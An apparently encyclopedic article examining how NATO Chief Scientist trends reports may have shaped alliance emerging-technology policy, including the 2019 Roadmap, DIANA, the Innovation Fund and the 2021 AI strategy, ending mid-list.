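# The influence of the NATO Chief Scientist's trends reports on alliance emerging-technology policy

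## The trends reports and the bodies they advise, to 2018

The NATO trends reports are public assessments of how science and technology may change defence over roughly the next twenty years. They are written by the Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS) at NATO headquarters in Brussels, part of the alliance's research body, the Science and Technology Organization (STO). The STO has published four editions, in 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2025. Over much the same period, NATO agreed its first list of priority technologies, two strategies for artificial intelligence, an accelerator for start-ups and a venture capital fund. It is hard to establish how much the reports influenced those decisions, partly because of how the alliance reaches them.

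### How NATO makes technology policy

NATO's member states adopt policy together in the North Atlantic Council, where each has a seat. NATO has no executive that can do so on its own authority. Ambassadors meet in the Council at least once a week, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* (2024); defence ministers usually meet three times a year, foreign ministers twice, and heads of state and government occasionally, at summits. A decision has the same validity whether ambassadors, ministers or leaders make it.

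NATO members consult, without voting, until they have a text that all of them can accept, and the same principle applies in every committee below the Council (NATO, 2023). The rule is more custom than law. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) notes that the founding treaty of 1949 does not mention it, and that some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003 after the allies disagreed over Iraq. A committee can also agree by silence. Its chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft is agreed if no member objects in time. The Chief Scientist used this procedure for *Establishing the Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts* (NATO Science & Technology Board, 2024), a proposal that would stand unless someone objected by 17:30 on 27 November.

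The International Staff, the civil servants at headquarters who support the committees and chair most of them, does much of the drafting. A proposal may also start with the Secretary General or a single ally. By the time a technology strategy reaches ministers, officials have written it and every government has had the chance to change it. Material from a scientific report can be added or removed at either stage, and it is usually hard to tell from the finished text who contributed what.

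The STO is one of several bodies that advise on alliance technology policy. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the military command responsible for future capabilities, runs its own studies of the future. The national armaments directors have a committee, and so do the officials who handle digital policy. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) names the digital policy committee as the lead committee for artificial intelligence and quantum technologies.

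### The STO and the Chief Scientist

The STO came out of the agency reform that NATO leaders agreed at their Lisbon summit in 2010, and it merged an older research organisation with an undersea research centre. NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023) lists its three executive bodies: a maritime research centre in La Spezia, a support office in Paris and the OCS in Brussels. The Science and Technology Board sits above them and reports to the Council. Its votes belong to national officials who typically run their own countries' defence research budgets. The alliance's science strategy (NATO, 2018) also gave the Board the task of keeping research coherent across the alliance by setting objectives and priorities.

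Nations largely fund and direct the STO's research. Some 5,000 to 6,000 scientists take part in its network, and according to the STO's *2024 Highlights*, their national employers pay them to work on national priorities. Specialist committees, known as the Panels and Group, organise their joint projects in fields such as sensors, vehicles and human performance. The STO has estimated that countries spend about €500 million a year on this collaborative programme, while NATO spends €6.6 million from its own budget to support it. A trends report therefore largely summarises what national defence laboratories already know, and those laboratories also advise the ministries that negotiate NATO's policies.

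The Chief Scientist chairs the NATO Science & Technology Board and is senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership. The OCS supports both roles. Those the Chief Scientist advises include the Council, the armaments directors and the Military Committee, in which the allies' senior officers sit. In 2024 the Chief Scientist told the Board that headquarters had been asking for more of this advice over the previous two years. That year's proposal included short papers, presentations, seminars and table-top exercises as ways of giving it. The trends reports are therefore the office's most visible product but not its only way of reaching decision-makers, since an idea from the OCS could reach a committee in a briefing without any public record.

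The reports' authority comes from the STO's 2012 charter, which Reding and Eaton (2020) quote in *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* as the basis for their own edition. In the charter, the Council told the STO to advise the leadership of NATO and of its nations on significant scientific issues, including the identification of emerging technologies and "the assessment of their impact on ...". *STO at a Glance* (NATO Science and Technology Organization, 2022), a brochure for the STO's tenth anniversary, described the same duty as identifying "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies" (EDTs). That was by then the alliance's official policy term, so the scientists seem to have adopted the policymakers' vocabulary, or at least come to share it.

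The charter requires the STO to give advice but does not require anyone to follow it. Reding and Eaton state in their disclaimer that the report "does not represent the official opinion or position of NATO" or of individual governments, and call it "considered advice". The 2025 edition, the STO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, has a nearly identical disclaimer. A government could therefore ignore a finding it disliked without having to overturn an official position.

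### Watch cards, scans and workshops

The early reports drew mainly on short documents called Technology Watch Cards. Experts in the Panels and Group write a card when they see research that could prove disruptive. They assess how mature it is and comment on what it might do for the alliance's forces and for an adversary's. Reding and Eaton had almost 100 cards to work from, current to February 2019, and reused some of the cards' text in the detailed appendices.

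A von Kármán Horizon Scan examines one subject in more depth. It is named after Theodore von Kármán, the Hungarian-American physicist who founded two of the STO's predecessors. Over two to six months, leading specialists and experienced senior officers review the state of research in a field, its outlook for the next decade, its military relevance and possible investments. By 2020 the STO had run scans on laser weapons, quantum technologies and three-dimensional optical imaging.

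After the first report, the OCS began organising workshops. The first was held at Neuilly-sur-Seine, near Paris, on 27 and 28 February 2018, with 50 participants from 21 countries (NATO, 2018). Research institutes from Germany, Finland, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada opened the morning with briefings on the technologies their countries were already monitoring. Representatives of the Panels and Group then reported on their watch cards. With facilitators from ACT, the participants wrote down technologies that might disrupt defence and arranged them as leaves on "trees", one for each broad category, with branches running from the near to the long term. They pruned the trees, moved ideas between them and voted for the branches with the greatest potential impact. They kept ten trees to present. A second workshop, also in 2018, was to bring in military personnel to consider how forces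 might use the technologies.

The method works well for collecting expert opinion quickly but much less well for producing original ideas, because the participants spent their first morning hearing what five national institutes already had on their lists.

The STO's own scientists were the first to use the trends reports. Thomas Killion, then Chief Scientist, wrote in the 2017 report that the cards were used to direct the STO's joint studies to the most important areas. Rother and Huiskamp's *Technology Trend Roadmapping for Modelling & Simulation* describes how a team in the STO's modelling and simulation group analysed what each of the more than fifteen disruptive trends the STO was monitoring meant for its own field, in order to guide later research. The reports therefore influenced a research programme, but one at some distance from the Council.

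### The 2017 report

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) published its *Tech Trends Report 2017* in August 2017. The STO intended it to be the first in a biennial series, and the second edition came out in March 2020. Killion presented the report as a snapshot of the watch cards. The STO wanted it to inform NATO and partner countries about trends likely to shape future operations, start a "strategic dialogue" about the research investments that allies should make, and open the contents of the cards to a general audience. The published text was the public release version of a Board document, so officials may have worked from a different version.

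To make the report, the STO first asked the Panels and Group to review and update their cards, then grouped related cards into twelve trends. It used the cards and open literature to write one page on each trend, covering opportunities, challenges, military applications and a current example. Finally, it sorted the trends by when their disruptive effect on military operations would probably peak: within six years, in six to twenty years, or after more than twenty. Experts from the Panels and Group reviewed every step.

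The STO took those time bands from NATO's defence planners, evidently so that planners could use the results. It did so before the series had any record of influencing anyone.

The twelve trends ranged from 3D printing to exoskeletons for soldiers. The STO placed artificial intelligence, meaning machines that match human reasoning and planning, in the most distant time band. It warned readers to treat the dates with care, since a discovery could turn twenty years into two and an obstacle could do the reverse. It chose only technologies that fell within the remit of the Panels and Group and suited international research, which is a sensible filter for a research organisation but a less obvious one for a ministry deciding what to buy or regulate.

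The pages draw on a mix of sources. Eleven of the twelve sources for the page on electromagnetic technology are the STO's own watch cards. For 3D printing, one in nine is a watch card. The rest include the consultancies Deloitte and PwC, the research institute RAND, the European Defence Agency and a trade website, while the page on mixed reality cites Wikipedia.

NATO planners already had another source of technology foresight by then. In 2015 ACT had produced a *Technology Trends Survey*, subtitled a "food-for-thought paper", for the NATO Defence Planning Process, through which the allies work out what forces and equipment they will need and who should provide them. The survey was meant mainly to help derive long-term requirements for that process. Reding and Eaton, who used it as a source, note that it found steady improvement across many fields and nothing especially radical, but singled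 out biotechnology, robotics, information technology, materials, energy, and space and hypersonic systems. Some of these are also on the list of priority technologies that allies agreed in 2019.

The survey had a defined place in a planning procedure, which the 2017 report lacked. A technology that appears in both an STO report and a later NATO plan may have reached the plan through ACT rather than through the report. The two routes were not fully separate, since ACT helped run the STO's workshops and supported the 2020 edition.

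### What would count as influence

The best evidence of influence would be a policy text that names a trends report. Every ally has to accept such a text, so a reference would show that the drafters knew of the report and that no government objected to citing it. The reference might still be a courtesy, added after the substance was settled. The lack of a reference is weaker evidence that a report had no influence. The timeline on NATO's innovation page lists about forty technology-policy milestones since December 2019, including an outside advisory group's publications but no trends reports. However, a list of milestones would not necessarily include the sources used in making policy.

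Statements by people who took part come next. Drafters, committee members or the scientists may say that a report contributed to a decision, and they can know things that were never written down. But they also have interests, so an author's claim that their own work was useful deserves some weight, but less than the same claim from the official who drafted the policy.

A match of content, where something specific appears first in a report and later in a policy, is weaker evidence still, and its strength depends on how specific the match is. If both documents merely call artificial intelligence important, that is not evidence of influence, because by 2017 practically every defence ministry thought so. An unusual way of dividing up a field, a distinctive definition or a mistake that the policy repeats would be stronger evidence.

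Even a close match between a report and a later policy can mislead if both drew on the same outside source. For example, a Dutch institute might brief an STO workshop on a new kind of sensor, which the OCS then includes in its next report. The institute might also brief the Dutch defence ministry, whose delegation then proposes a sentence about the sensor for a NATO strategy. The wording of the two texts would agree even if nobody who negotiated the strategy had opened the report. Such overlap was possible in practice, because the 2018 workshop began with national briefings, and Reding and Eaton drew on the market research firm Gartner and on published British, Canadian and US Army studies that any official in Brussels could also read. If the shared item appears in those earlier sources, the match cannot show whether the policy borrowed from the report or from them.

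Chronological order alone is the weakest evidence of influence. The 2017 report preceded NATO's first list of priority technologies by more than two years, but so did ACT's survey and many consultancy papers. Dates are more useful for ruling out claims of influence, since a policy that ministers approved in October cannot rest on a report published the following March. The policy could still have drawn on a draft if the people writing the two documents were talking to each other.

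## The 2019 technology roadmap and the 2020 trends report

In October 2019, NATO defence ministers approved the Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDT) Roadmap and, with it, the alliance's first official list of priority technologies. The second trends report came out five months later, so any influence on the list must have come from the work done to prepare the report. The STO had been collecting material since 2018 and took part in the staff debate that preceded the ministers' decision.

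### From the workshops to the ministers' decision

According to Reding and Eaton, the STO's two workshops in 2018 identified ten technology areas and three broader themes: ethics, culture and the environment. The STO also produced its horizon scan of quantum sensing and communications that year. It had therefore already done a good deal of work on emerging technologies before headquarters began to address them seriously.

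The framework for future operations from NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), *FFAO 2018* (2018), described artificial intelligence as a "game-changer" and added discussion of legal and ethical questions. ACT also claims the Roadmap as its own, stating in a news item of 27 June, *NATO Defence Ministers Meeting* (2019), that it had "initiated" the Roadmap in 2018. The item described a programme of quick demonstrations in realistic operational conditions to show what the technologies could do for the alliance and what an enemy could do with them.

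At their meeting in Brussels on 26 and 27 June 2019, the ministers discussed new technologies with the EU's foreign policy chief and their Finnish and Swedish counterparts. General André Lanata, ACT's commander, addressed them on innovation and disruptive technologies. After the meeting (which Reding and Eaton place in July), ACT, the STO and the International Staff's division for emerging security challenges "engaged in a vigorous debate" about the subject. There seems to be no public record of who argued for what.

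On 1 October Lanata hosted the North Atlantic Council and the Military Committee at Genval, outside Brussels, to discuss how disruptive technologies would affect future security. NATO presented the event as a follow-up to the 2018 Brussels summit, where leaders had promised to improve the alliance's intelligence and decision-making. Just over three weeks later the ministers approved the Roadmap.

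The ministers' approval of the Roadmap attracted little notice. NATO's (2019) summary of the meeting of 24 and 25 October covered Syria, Afghanistan, defence spending and requirements for 5G networks, but not the Roadmap. The UK government's *Defence Secretary meets NATO allies to discuss security challenges* (2019) mentioned a discussion of artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles, but did not name the Roadmap either. The October date comes from a booklet that NATO (2019) issued on 29 November, shortly before the alliance's leaders met in London. NATO's current timeline instead dates the Roadmap to December 2019 and attributes it to the leaders. The two dates are compatible, because the leaders endorsed in December what ministers had approved in October. The October date matters more for the question of influence, because ministers had settled the list by then.

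### What NATO has disclosed about the Roadmap

NATO does not appear to have published the Roadmap. The fullest public description is a single sentence at the end of the November booklet. According to that sentence, the Roadmap would help structure NATO's work across key technology areas and let allies consider what the technologies meant for deterrence and defence, military capability development, legal and ethical norms, and arms control. A shorter entry on NATO's timeline calls the document an "Implementation Roadmap", lists the seven areas, and gives only deterrence, defence and capability development as examples of what allies should consider.

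The booklet describes a framework for organising policy work, which is hard to reconcile with ACT's description in June of a series of field demonstrations. ACT's project may have grown into the document that ministers approved, or the two may have had little in common beyond the name. Outsiders also cannot check whether the Roadmap cites the STO's workshops or watch cards.

### Four lists compared

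The lists are public, and the table below lines up the twelve areas of the 2017 report, the ten from the 2018 workshops, the ministers' seven and the eight in the 2020 report. NATO has not published a key for matching the lists, so some of the pairings are debatable.

| Subject | 2017 report | 2018 workshops | Ministers, 2019 | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Predictive analytics; everywhere computing; sensors are everywhere; social media | Computing superiority; assured connectivity; sensors | Data | Data |
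| Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Applications of artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Autonomy | Unmanned air vehicles | Autonomous systems and countermeasures | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Space | – | Space | Space | Space |
| Hypersonics | Hypersonic vehicles | New weapons | Hypersonics | Hypersonics |
| Quantum | – | – | Quantum technologies | Quantum |
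| Biology and the human body | Soldier systems | Human capability enhancement | Biotechnology and human enhancement | Biotechnology and human enhancement |
| Materials and energy | Additive manufacturing; advanced materials | Manufacturing; energy | – | Materials |
| No clear successor | Electromagnetic dominance; mixed reality | – | – | – |

Artificial intelligence is on all four lists, and so is autonomy if unmanned aircraft count as an early version of it. The workshops added space but had no separate heading for hypersonics, which presumably fell under "new weapons". Ministers restored hypersonics by name. In the 2020 report, the data heading includes more of the earlier topics than any other. It covers analytics, communications, decision-making and sensors, which made up about a third of the 2017 list. Electromagnetic dominance and mixed reality no longer have their own headings, although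 Reding and Eaton discuss both in passing.

The ministers' list differs from the STO's earlier ones mainly in its omissions. Both the 2017 report and the workshops had included manufacturing, and each had a further heading for either materials or energy, but none of these is among the ministers' seven. If the Roadmap had drawn only on the STO's lists, at least one of them would probably have been included.

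ACT's papers match the seven areas about as well as the STO's do. Its 2015 survey identified biotechnology, robotics, and space and hypersonic systems. Its 2018 framework, in Reding and Eaton's summary, described future wars involving autonomous systems, human enhancement and large-scale data analysis. An official could have derived six of the seven areas from those two documents alone.

Quantum is the exception, because neither ACT's survey nor the STO's two lists had it as a heading. The STO's 2018 scan is perhaps the most likely source inside NATO, so quantum is the best candidate for a contribution from the scientists. The case is still weak, because allied governments did not need NATO to tell them about quantum technology. Reding and Eaton's bibliography includes a 2014 survey of the field by Britain's defence laboratory and a 2016 European manifesto.

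### Influence in both directions

The scientists Reding and Eaton claim in an appendix on method that the work underlying the report "informed, and was in turn informed by, these developments", meaning the staff debate and the Roadmap.

The introduction to the 2020 report explains that the STO, in consultation with NATO staff, first selected the areas most likely to disrupt the alliance. It later combined these with the categories ministers had approved and added one more. The report's structure therefore came largely from the Roadmap. The report cautions that many other groupings exist and says only that this one had "proven useful for our purposes".

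The first half of Reding and Eaton's statement is much vaguer, because they do not name any technology that the STO put on the list or any passage that it drafted. Their statement is good evidence that the STO took part in the debate, but weak evidence that it changed the result.

The report's introduction also states that it provides context for work that "will underpin" the development of the Roadmap. The future tense is odd in a document published five months after ministers approved the Roadmap. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. Ministers may instead have approved an outline that officials still had to fill in, which would fit the title "Implementation Roadmap". In that case, the report was meant to help with the stage that followed the choice of the seven areas.

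The STO's annual report, *2019 Highlights* (NATO Science & Technology Organization, 2020), gives a similar impression. The STO published it in June 2020 but evidently wrote it earlier, because it describes the trends report as still to come. It presents the seven areas as technologies that the alliance "seeks to explore and exploit", and then sets out the STO's response. In 2020 the STO would shape its programmes around the areas, and the trends report would assess them systematically for planners and decision-makers. The chapter does not claim that the STO helped to choose them. An annual report is a natural place to take credit, so the omission counts a little against strong influence, though the STO may have thought it improper to claim a part in a decision that belonged to ministers.

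According to the same chapter, well over 40% of the 855 projects the STO had run since 2014 related directly to the seven areas, and data, artificial intelligence and autonomy had long been central to its work. National defence laboratories do most of that research. Ministers had therefore either chosen fields their own laboratories were already working on or defined the categories so broadly that much of any defence research programme would fit. In either case, they could have arrived at the list without the STO persuading them.

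When the trends report appeared, NATO introduced it as an assessment of technologies that leaders had endorsed in London the previous December. Mircea Geoană, then Deputy Secretary General, said that it would "guide research at NATO and our Allies". A conference group at Wilton Park, the British conference centre, later concluded that NATO had developed its list of technologies iteratively, through research, internal debate and policy development. This conclusion is consistent with the STO's account of influence in both directions, but it does not show how much each side contributed.

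### Materials, the eighth area

The STO added one area, novel materials and manufacturing. Reding and Eaton describe it as one for "future consideration and development by the STO". They justify including it by noting that 3D printing, already widely used in industry, was becoming more disruptive, while new materials and manufacturing with living cells were only emerging. Bryan Wells, who had become Chief Scientist in July 2019, had already listed novel materials in his foreword to the annual report as an emerging and disruptive technology, along with artificial intelligence and quantum.

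The 2020 report departed from official policy by including materials, a subject from the STO's own earlier lists that ministers had left out. The STO could do this without asking anyone because the report did not represent NATO's official position. Materials became part of official policy only later, along with energy and communications.

### How the report rated technologies

Reding and Eaton chose their technologies by different criteria from those used in 2017. A technology had to be achievable at acceptable cost within twenty years, pose a serious challenge to allied forces, and significantly affect decisions about capabilities or planning. They then divided each of the eight areas into two to four narrower "focus areas" and gave each focus area four ratings.

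*Impact* is the expected gain in some aspect of military performance, such as range, accuracy, survivability or affordability. A gain of 10 to 50% counts as moderate and one of 50 to 100% as high. Anything above that counts as revolutionary, as does the ability to do something previously impractical or impossible. Reding and Eaton took the scale from Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and call it "somewhat subjective and imprecise".

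*Attention* is the stage that public interest has reached, from the first excitement about a discovery ("trigger") through "expectation", "disillusionment" and "enlightenment" to routine use ("productivity"). The *technology readiness level* (TRL) measures a technology's current maturity on a scale that NASA devised. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 9, a system has been shown to work in actual use. The *horizon* is the year by which the technology should be fully mature.

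The ratings for materials and artificial intelligence were as follows.

| Area | Focus area | Impact | Attention | TRL | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Novel materials | High | Trigger | 2 | 2040 |
| Materials | Additive manufacturing | Moderate | Enlightenment | 7 | 2025 |
| Materials | Energy storage | Moderate | Trigger | 5 | 2030 |
| Artificial intelligence | Advanced algorithms | Revolutionary | Expectation | 4 | 2030 |
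| Artificial intelligence | Applied AI | Revolutionary | Expectation | 6 | 2030 |
| Artificial intelligence | Human-machine symbiosis | High | Trigger | 4 | 2035 |

Novel materials include graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Their rating means that they might improve some aspect of performance by 50 to 100%, but that in 2020 researchers had only formulated the concept or application, and maturity was twenty years away. Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, was expected to bring a smaller gain of 10 to 50%, but it had reached prototype demonstrations and was expected to mature in five years. A planner could reasonably conclude that armies should prepare to print spare parts in the field, while graphene armour should remain in laboratory research for now.

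That is useful advice, and an average for the whole area would have hidden it. But the numbers are less reliable than they look. Reding and Eaton put 3D printing for military applications at TRL 4 to 6 in the text just above the materials table, yet the table lists it at 7. The table also gives "novel materials" a single rating of 2, although their readiness covered nearly the whole scale. Reding and Eaton note that some graphene products, including adhesives, were already on sale and so at level 9, while most applications were far less mature.

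### The ratings for artificial intelligence

Reding and Eaton gave artificial intelligence some of the highest ratings in the report. They rated two of its three focus areas revolutionary and expected both to mature by 2030. The 2017 report had put artificial intelligence in its most distant time band, but much of the change comes from a broader definition. Reding and Eaton used a US Air Force definition that covers any task normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. Software that already existed in 2020 met this definition. They considered human-level general intelligence separately, describing it as "perhaps even chimeric", and thought it unlikely within twenty years.

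The first of the three focus areas, advanced algorithms, covers improvements in the underlying methods, such as systems that learn from less data or resist deliberate deception. Applied AI means using those methods on military problems, from electronic warfare to network defence. Human-machine symbiosis means people and software working together as trusted partners, which requires systems that can explain their recommendations. Reding and Eaton expected this last area to take longest, and they foresaw particular trouble for NATO because allies differed in their standards for testing such systems and in how much they trusted them.

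The text is more pessimistic about AI than the table. It refers to "early indications that AI research is reaching a plateau" and to fears of another "AI winter", a period of slow progress and disappointment. No plateau followed. The more lasting problem is that the table had no place to record such doubts, so a reader who looked only at the ratings would have seen a revolutionary technology due in ten years, with no sign that its assessors suspected progress might soon stall.

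### What a planner could do with the ratings

The ratings are most useful for comparing technologies that depend on each other. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were at TRL 5 and due in 2025, while countermeasures were at TRL 3 and due in 2030. Even if both dates are wrong by a few years, the order suggests that the missiles will arrive before a good defence against them, and defence ministries can plan for that gap.

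The tables do not show how likely any of this is. Each horizon is a single year without a range, and every horizon in the report falls on a multiple of five. Reding and Eaton cite some evidence that past forecasts of this kind did well over broad time spans, which supports the general ordering more than the particular dates. The impact scale also gives different kinds of improvement the same rating, so a weapon that flies 60% further and one that is 60% more affordable would both rate as high. The tables have no column for cost or for rival countries' progress.

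The attention rating has the weakest basis. It draws partly on Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve on which interest in a new technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, collapses, and then recovers as people learn its real uses. Reding and Eaton acknowledge the criticism that nobody can place a technology precisely on this curve, and they keep only the names of its phases. They supplement these phases with Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to its own peak. They found that the search data, which reflect attention of any kind, good or bad, did not follow the shape of Gartner's idealised curve of expectations.

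Neither source is well suited to weapons. Gartner assesses technologies for a general business audience, and few businesses buy hypersonic missiles. The report rates hypersonics as "trigger", the stage for new discoveries, although research on it went back seventy years. The attention a technology receives might still help a planner guess where private money will go next, or be wary of a fashionable proposal, but it does not show whether the technology works.

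In *NATO: political choices for disruptive technologies*, Benoit d'Aboville, France's ambassador to the alliance from 2000 to 2005, called the report "a good starting point" for a complicated political debate. He repeated its division between five areas that were already disruptive or would be within ten years (data, artificial intelligence, autonomy, space and hypersonics) and three that would take ten to twenty years (quantum, biotechnology and materials). He singled out autonomy, space, hypersonics and quantum because many allies had already made them national priorities.

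## NATO 2030, the 2021 AI strategy, DIANA and the Innovation Fund, 2020 to 2022

In December 2019, NATO's leaders met in London and asked Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg to lead a "forward-looking reflection process", which became NATO 2030. The process had just begun when the second trends report came out in March 2020. It ended at the Brussels summit in June 2021, where the leaders agreed to create an accelerator for start-ups and a venture capital fund. The timing was very good for the STO's scientists, but they had a lot of competition for influence.

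### Advice for NATO 2030

At the end of March 2020 Stoltenberg appointed a Reflection Group of ten independent experts, co-chaired by Thomas de Maizière of Germany and Wess Mitchell of the United States. He launched NATO 2030 publicly on 8 June, and in July he set up an Advisory Group on EDTs, with twelve experts from business and universities. The NATO 2030 Young Leaders Group (2021) covered emerging technologies in part of its own report. According to its *2020 ICDE Report* (2023), NATO Allied Command Transformation made a major effort in 2020 to advise the Military Committee on these technologies.

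The Reflection Group held more than ninety meetings by video with over two hundred people. Its report, *NATO 2030: United for a New Era* (2020), makes 138 recommendations but does not mention the trends reports or the Chief Scientist. It refers to the STO's work once, in a recommendation for talks with the EU on artificial intelligence, where the Group suggests coordinating the STO's joint research programme with EU-funded research. In a passage on how NATO looks ahead, the Group lists the intelligence division, the policy planning unit and regular meetings of senior staff, but not the STO.

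The Group also wanted allies to base a common strategy on "an Alliance-wide EDT threat assessment and an analysis of opportunities". The STO had published something close to that eight months earlier. The Group's members may not have known the report well, or they may have had in mind a more political document that could draw on secret intelligence. Someone from the OCS may have briefed them at their seminar on innovation, science and technology on 30 July, but their chronology does not name the speakers.

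Two of the Group's ideas, each covered in no more than a few lines, resemble what leaders later agreed. The Group suggested that NATO consider a North Atlantic equivalent of DARPA, the US agency that funds high-risk military research, or of the European Defence Fund. In a separate chapter on staffing and budgets, it mentioned investing venture capital in start-ups through a trust fund as one way for NATO to adopt new technology.

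### "Foster and Protect"

In February 2021, defence ministers endorsed "Foster and Protect", an overall strategy for the priority technologies. According to NATO, "foster" means developing and adopting technologies with both military and civilian uses. "Protect" covers defending against hostile use of new technologies and keeping rivals from interfering with allied research and companies. C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO's new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech* (2021) reported that the strategy would involve closer ties with innovation hubs, dedicated funding and attention to export problems. NATO would write a separate strategy for each priority technology, starting with artificial intelligence and data.

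The strategy kept the Roadmap's seven areas, so whatever influence the STO had on that list in 2019 carried over. There is little sign of further STO influence. NATO's account of the strategy names the Advisory Group as a source of outside views. The strategy was already in preparation by November 2020, when the Reflection Group urged allies to agree on it as soon as possible.

Some of the preparatory work was not public. The German Marshall Fund's *Innovation as Adaptation* reports that from 2020 the NATO Innovation Board, an internal body that coordinates innovation across the organisation, presented white papers on all the priority technologies. The STO would have been an obvious contributor, and its annual report, *NATO STO Highlights 2020* (2020), describes support for innovation as a particular focus that year. If the scientists did affect the strategy, they more likely did so through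 internal papers like these than through the published trends report.

### The Advisory Group's proposals

The Advisory Group on EDTs had a much more direct connection with the accelerator and the fund. It presented recommendations to the Innovation Board in September 2020 and published its first annual report early the next year. (DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the trade association whose director-general sat in the group, dates the report to 25 February; NATO gives March.) The group made four recommendations:

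- improve knowledge of technology throughout NATO;
- establish a network of innovation centres;
- create new ways to finance innovation with private companies, both small and large;
- form partnerships with industry and universities.

The second and third correspond to the accelerator and the fund. C4ISRNET's *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence* also traced both to this report and compared the proposed accelerator to DARPA.

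The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies claimed a large part in what followed in its second report, *Annual Report 2021* (2021). It said it had "advocated the creation of a NATO-wide innovation accelerator network", which NATO then incorporated into the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). It also said it had contributed to DIANA's charter and helped officials structure the NATO Innovation Fund. The group had an interest in claiming this influence, but it named the documents and decisions it had worked on, in a report that NATO itself issued. Reding and Eaton's statement that their work had "informed" the Roadmap was far less specific. The group's chair, Deeph Chana of Imperial College London, later became DIANA's first managing director.

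The group's language also appeared in NATO speeches. Swinscow-Hall's *NATO should be a global driver of a values-based innovation agenda* summarised the first report for Imperial College. On 18 March 2021, Mircea Geoană, the Deputy Secretary General, told a cybersecurity forum that the alliance should be the "global driver" of a "values-based approach" to innovation in defence (NATO, 2021). Izabela Albrycht co-founded the forum and was a member of the Advisory Group. Geoană may have taken the phrase from the group, or both may have taken it from NATO staff, since the group's secretariat was in the International Staff's division for emerging security challenges.

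The dates complicate the Advisory Group's claim somewhat. NATO's timeline has DIANA and the fund beginning to take shape in June 2020, a month before the group existed. The timeline may reflect hindsight, or officials may already have had a rough idea that they wanted outsiders to develop and endorse. The Reflection Group's suggestions were also published first. The safest conclusion is that the idea of an accelerator was circulating by mid-2020 and that the Advisory Group did most to turn it into a design.

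The trends report could have contributed to that circulation only in a general way, because it assesses technologies, while the Advisory Group's main complaint was about institutions. The group wrote that NATO lacked effective ways to work with disruptive innovators, particularly universities and small companies. Reding and Eaton had called NATO's scientific community "the original NATO innovation engine", so they and the group evidently saw the starting point differently. At least one member of the group had ties to the STO. Mart Noorma, an Estonian robotics executive, represented his country on the STO's vehicle panel and led STO study teams.

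### How DIANA and the fund work

On 14 June 2021, the leaders of the 30 allies agreed to launch DIANA and the Innovation Fund. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) presents the alliance's recent steps on technology as building on the 2019 Roadmap. Foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022, and 21 allies agreed on the framework for the fund that month.

DIANA runs competitions in which it publishes a military or security problem and companies propose solutions. The companies it selects enter an accelerator programme at one of its sites, many of which are attached to universities. They receive a grant and advice on selling to defence ministries, and can test their products at affiliated centres. The Advisory Group also wanted DIANA to keep a list of trusted investors, so that a company would not have to take money from a rival state. The group saw the arrangement as "a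 rapid adoption service" that would take a technology from concept through testing to use.

The NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in start-ups rather than giving them grants, using €1 billion from the participating countries. The Advisory Group wanted it to be separate from DIANA, so that it could turn down DIANA's companies and back others at any level of technical maturity. It also wanted the fund to provide "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return, and hoped that profits would eventually let the fund finance itself. NATO's backing should make it easier for a small company to attract other investors.

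NATO adopted only part of the group's thinking. The group defined dual-use technology as something that serves NATO's tactical needs and also reduces insecurity worldwide, such as a system that improves naval combat and can also help stop human trafficking or illegal fishing. NATO uses the ordinary definition, a technology with both military and civilian applications. The group had warned that DIANA would merely repeat earlier initiatives if it gave up the broader aim.

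Participation in the fund is voluntary. Seventeen allies signed up in October 2021 to develop it, and 22 had committed by the Madrid summit in June 2022. Finland and Sweden later brought the number to 24. The list of signatories in Breaking Defense's *NATO leaders establish new €1B innovation fund, accelerator* (2022) includes neither the United States nor Canada, although Stoltenberg had called the fund and DIANA "true transatlantic endeavours" at the October meeting (NATO, 2021). France is also missing from the list.

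### Results to 2026

DIANA opened its first regional office at Imperial College in March 2023 and launched three pilot challenges that June. In November it selected 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants. In March 2024 it expanded its network from 11 accelerator sites to 23 and from 90 test centres to 182, across 28 countries. It selected more than 70 companies for the 2025 programme and 150 for 2026.

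The fund appointed its investment team in the summer of 2023 and announced its first direct investments a year later. They included ARX Robotics, a German maker of uncrewed ground vehicles, and Fractile, a British designer of chips for AI.

These figures show that many companies want to take part and that NATO built the network quickly, but they give much less information about the effect on allied forces. The Advisory Group had proposed counting defence contracts and further investment as well as participants, and said DIANA would succeed if its companies' products went into real use. NATO's timeline gives the numbers of applicants, sites and test centres, but no total for products that armed forces have bought. But the group also warned against judging DIANA by its early years.

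DIANA's challenge topics do not follow the trends reports closely. The three pilot challenges covered energy resilience, secure information sharing, and sensing and surveillance. These are practical problems rather than fields of technology, so a company could answer the surveillance challenge with a quantum sensor, a drone or better software. Reding and Eaton covered energy storage and sensors, but so did most defence research programmes. The 2026 topics, which include autonomy and space operations, are closer to the reports' headings, but NATO's official list had used the same headings since 2019.

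The Advisory Group had wanted DIANA to do its own horizon scanning through contact with the innovators who applied to it, which would partly duplicate the STO's technology watch. The group's second report does give the STO a possible role in providing technical checks on companies in which the fund might invest. This would be useful work, but the STO's experts would be judging individual companies, which does not require a twenty-year forecast.

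### The 2021 AI strategy

Artificial intelligence was the first of the priority technologies to get its own strategy. The strategy was planned for summer 2021, but defence ministers agreed it on 21 October, together with the alliance's first policy on exploiting data. NATO (2021) published only a summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full text cites the trends reports or other sources.

NATO's summary sets out four aims:

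- to lead by example in the responsible use of AI for defence;
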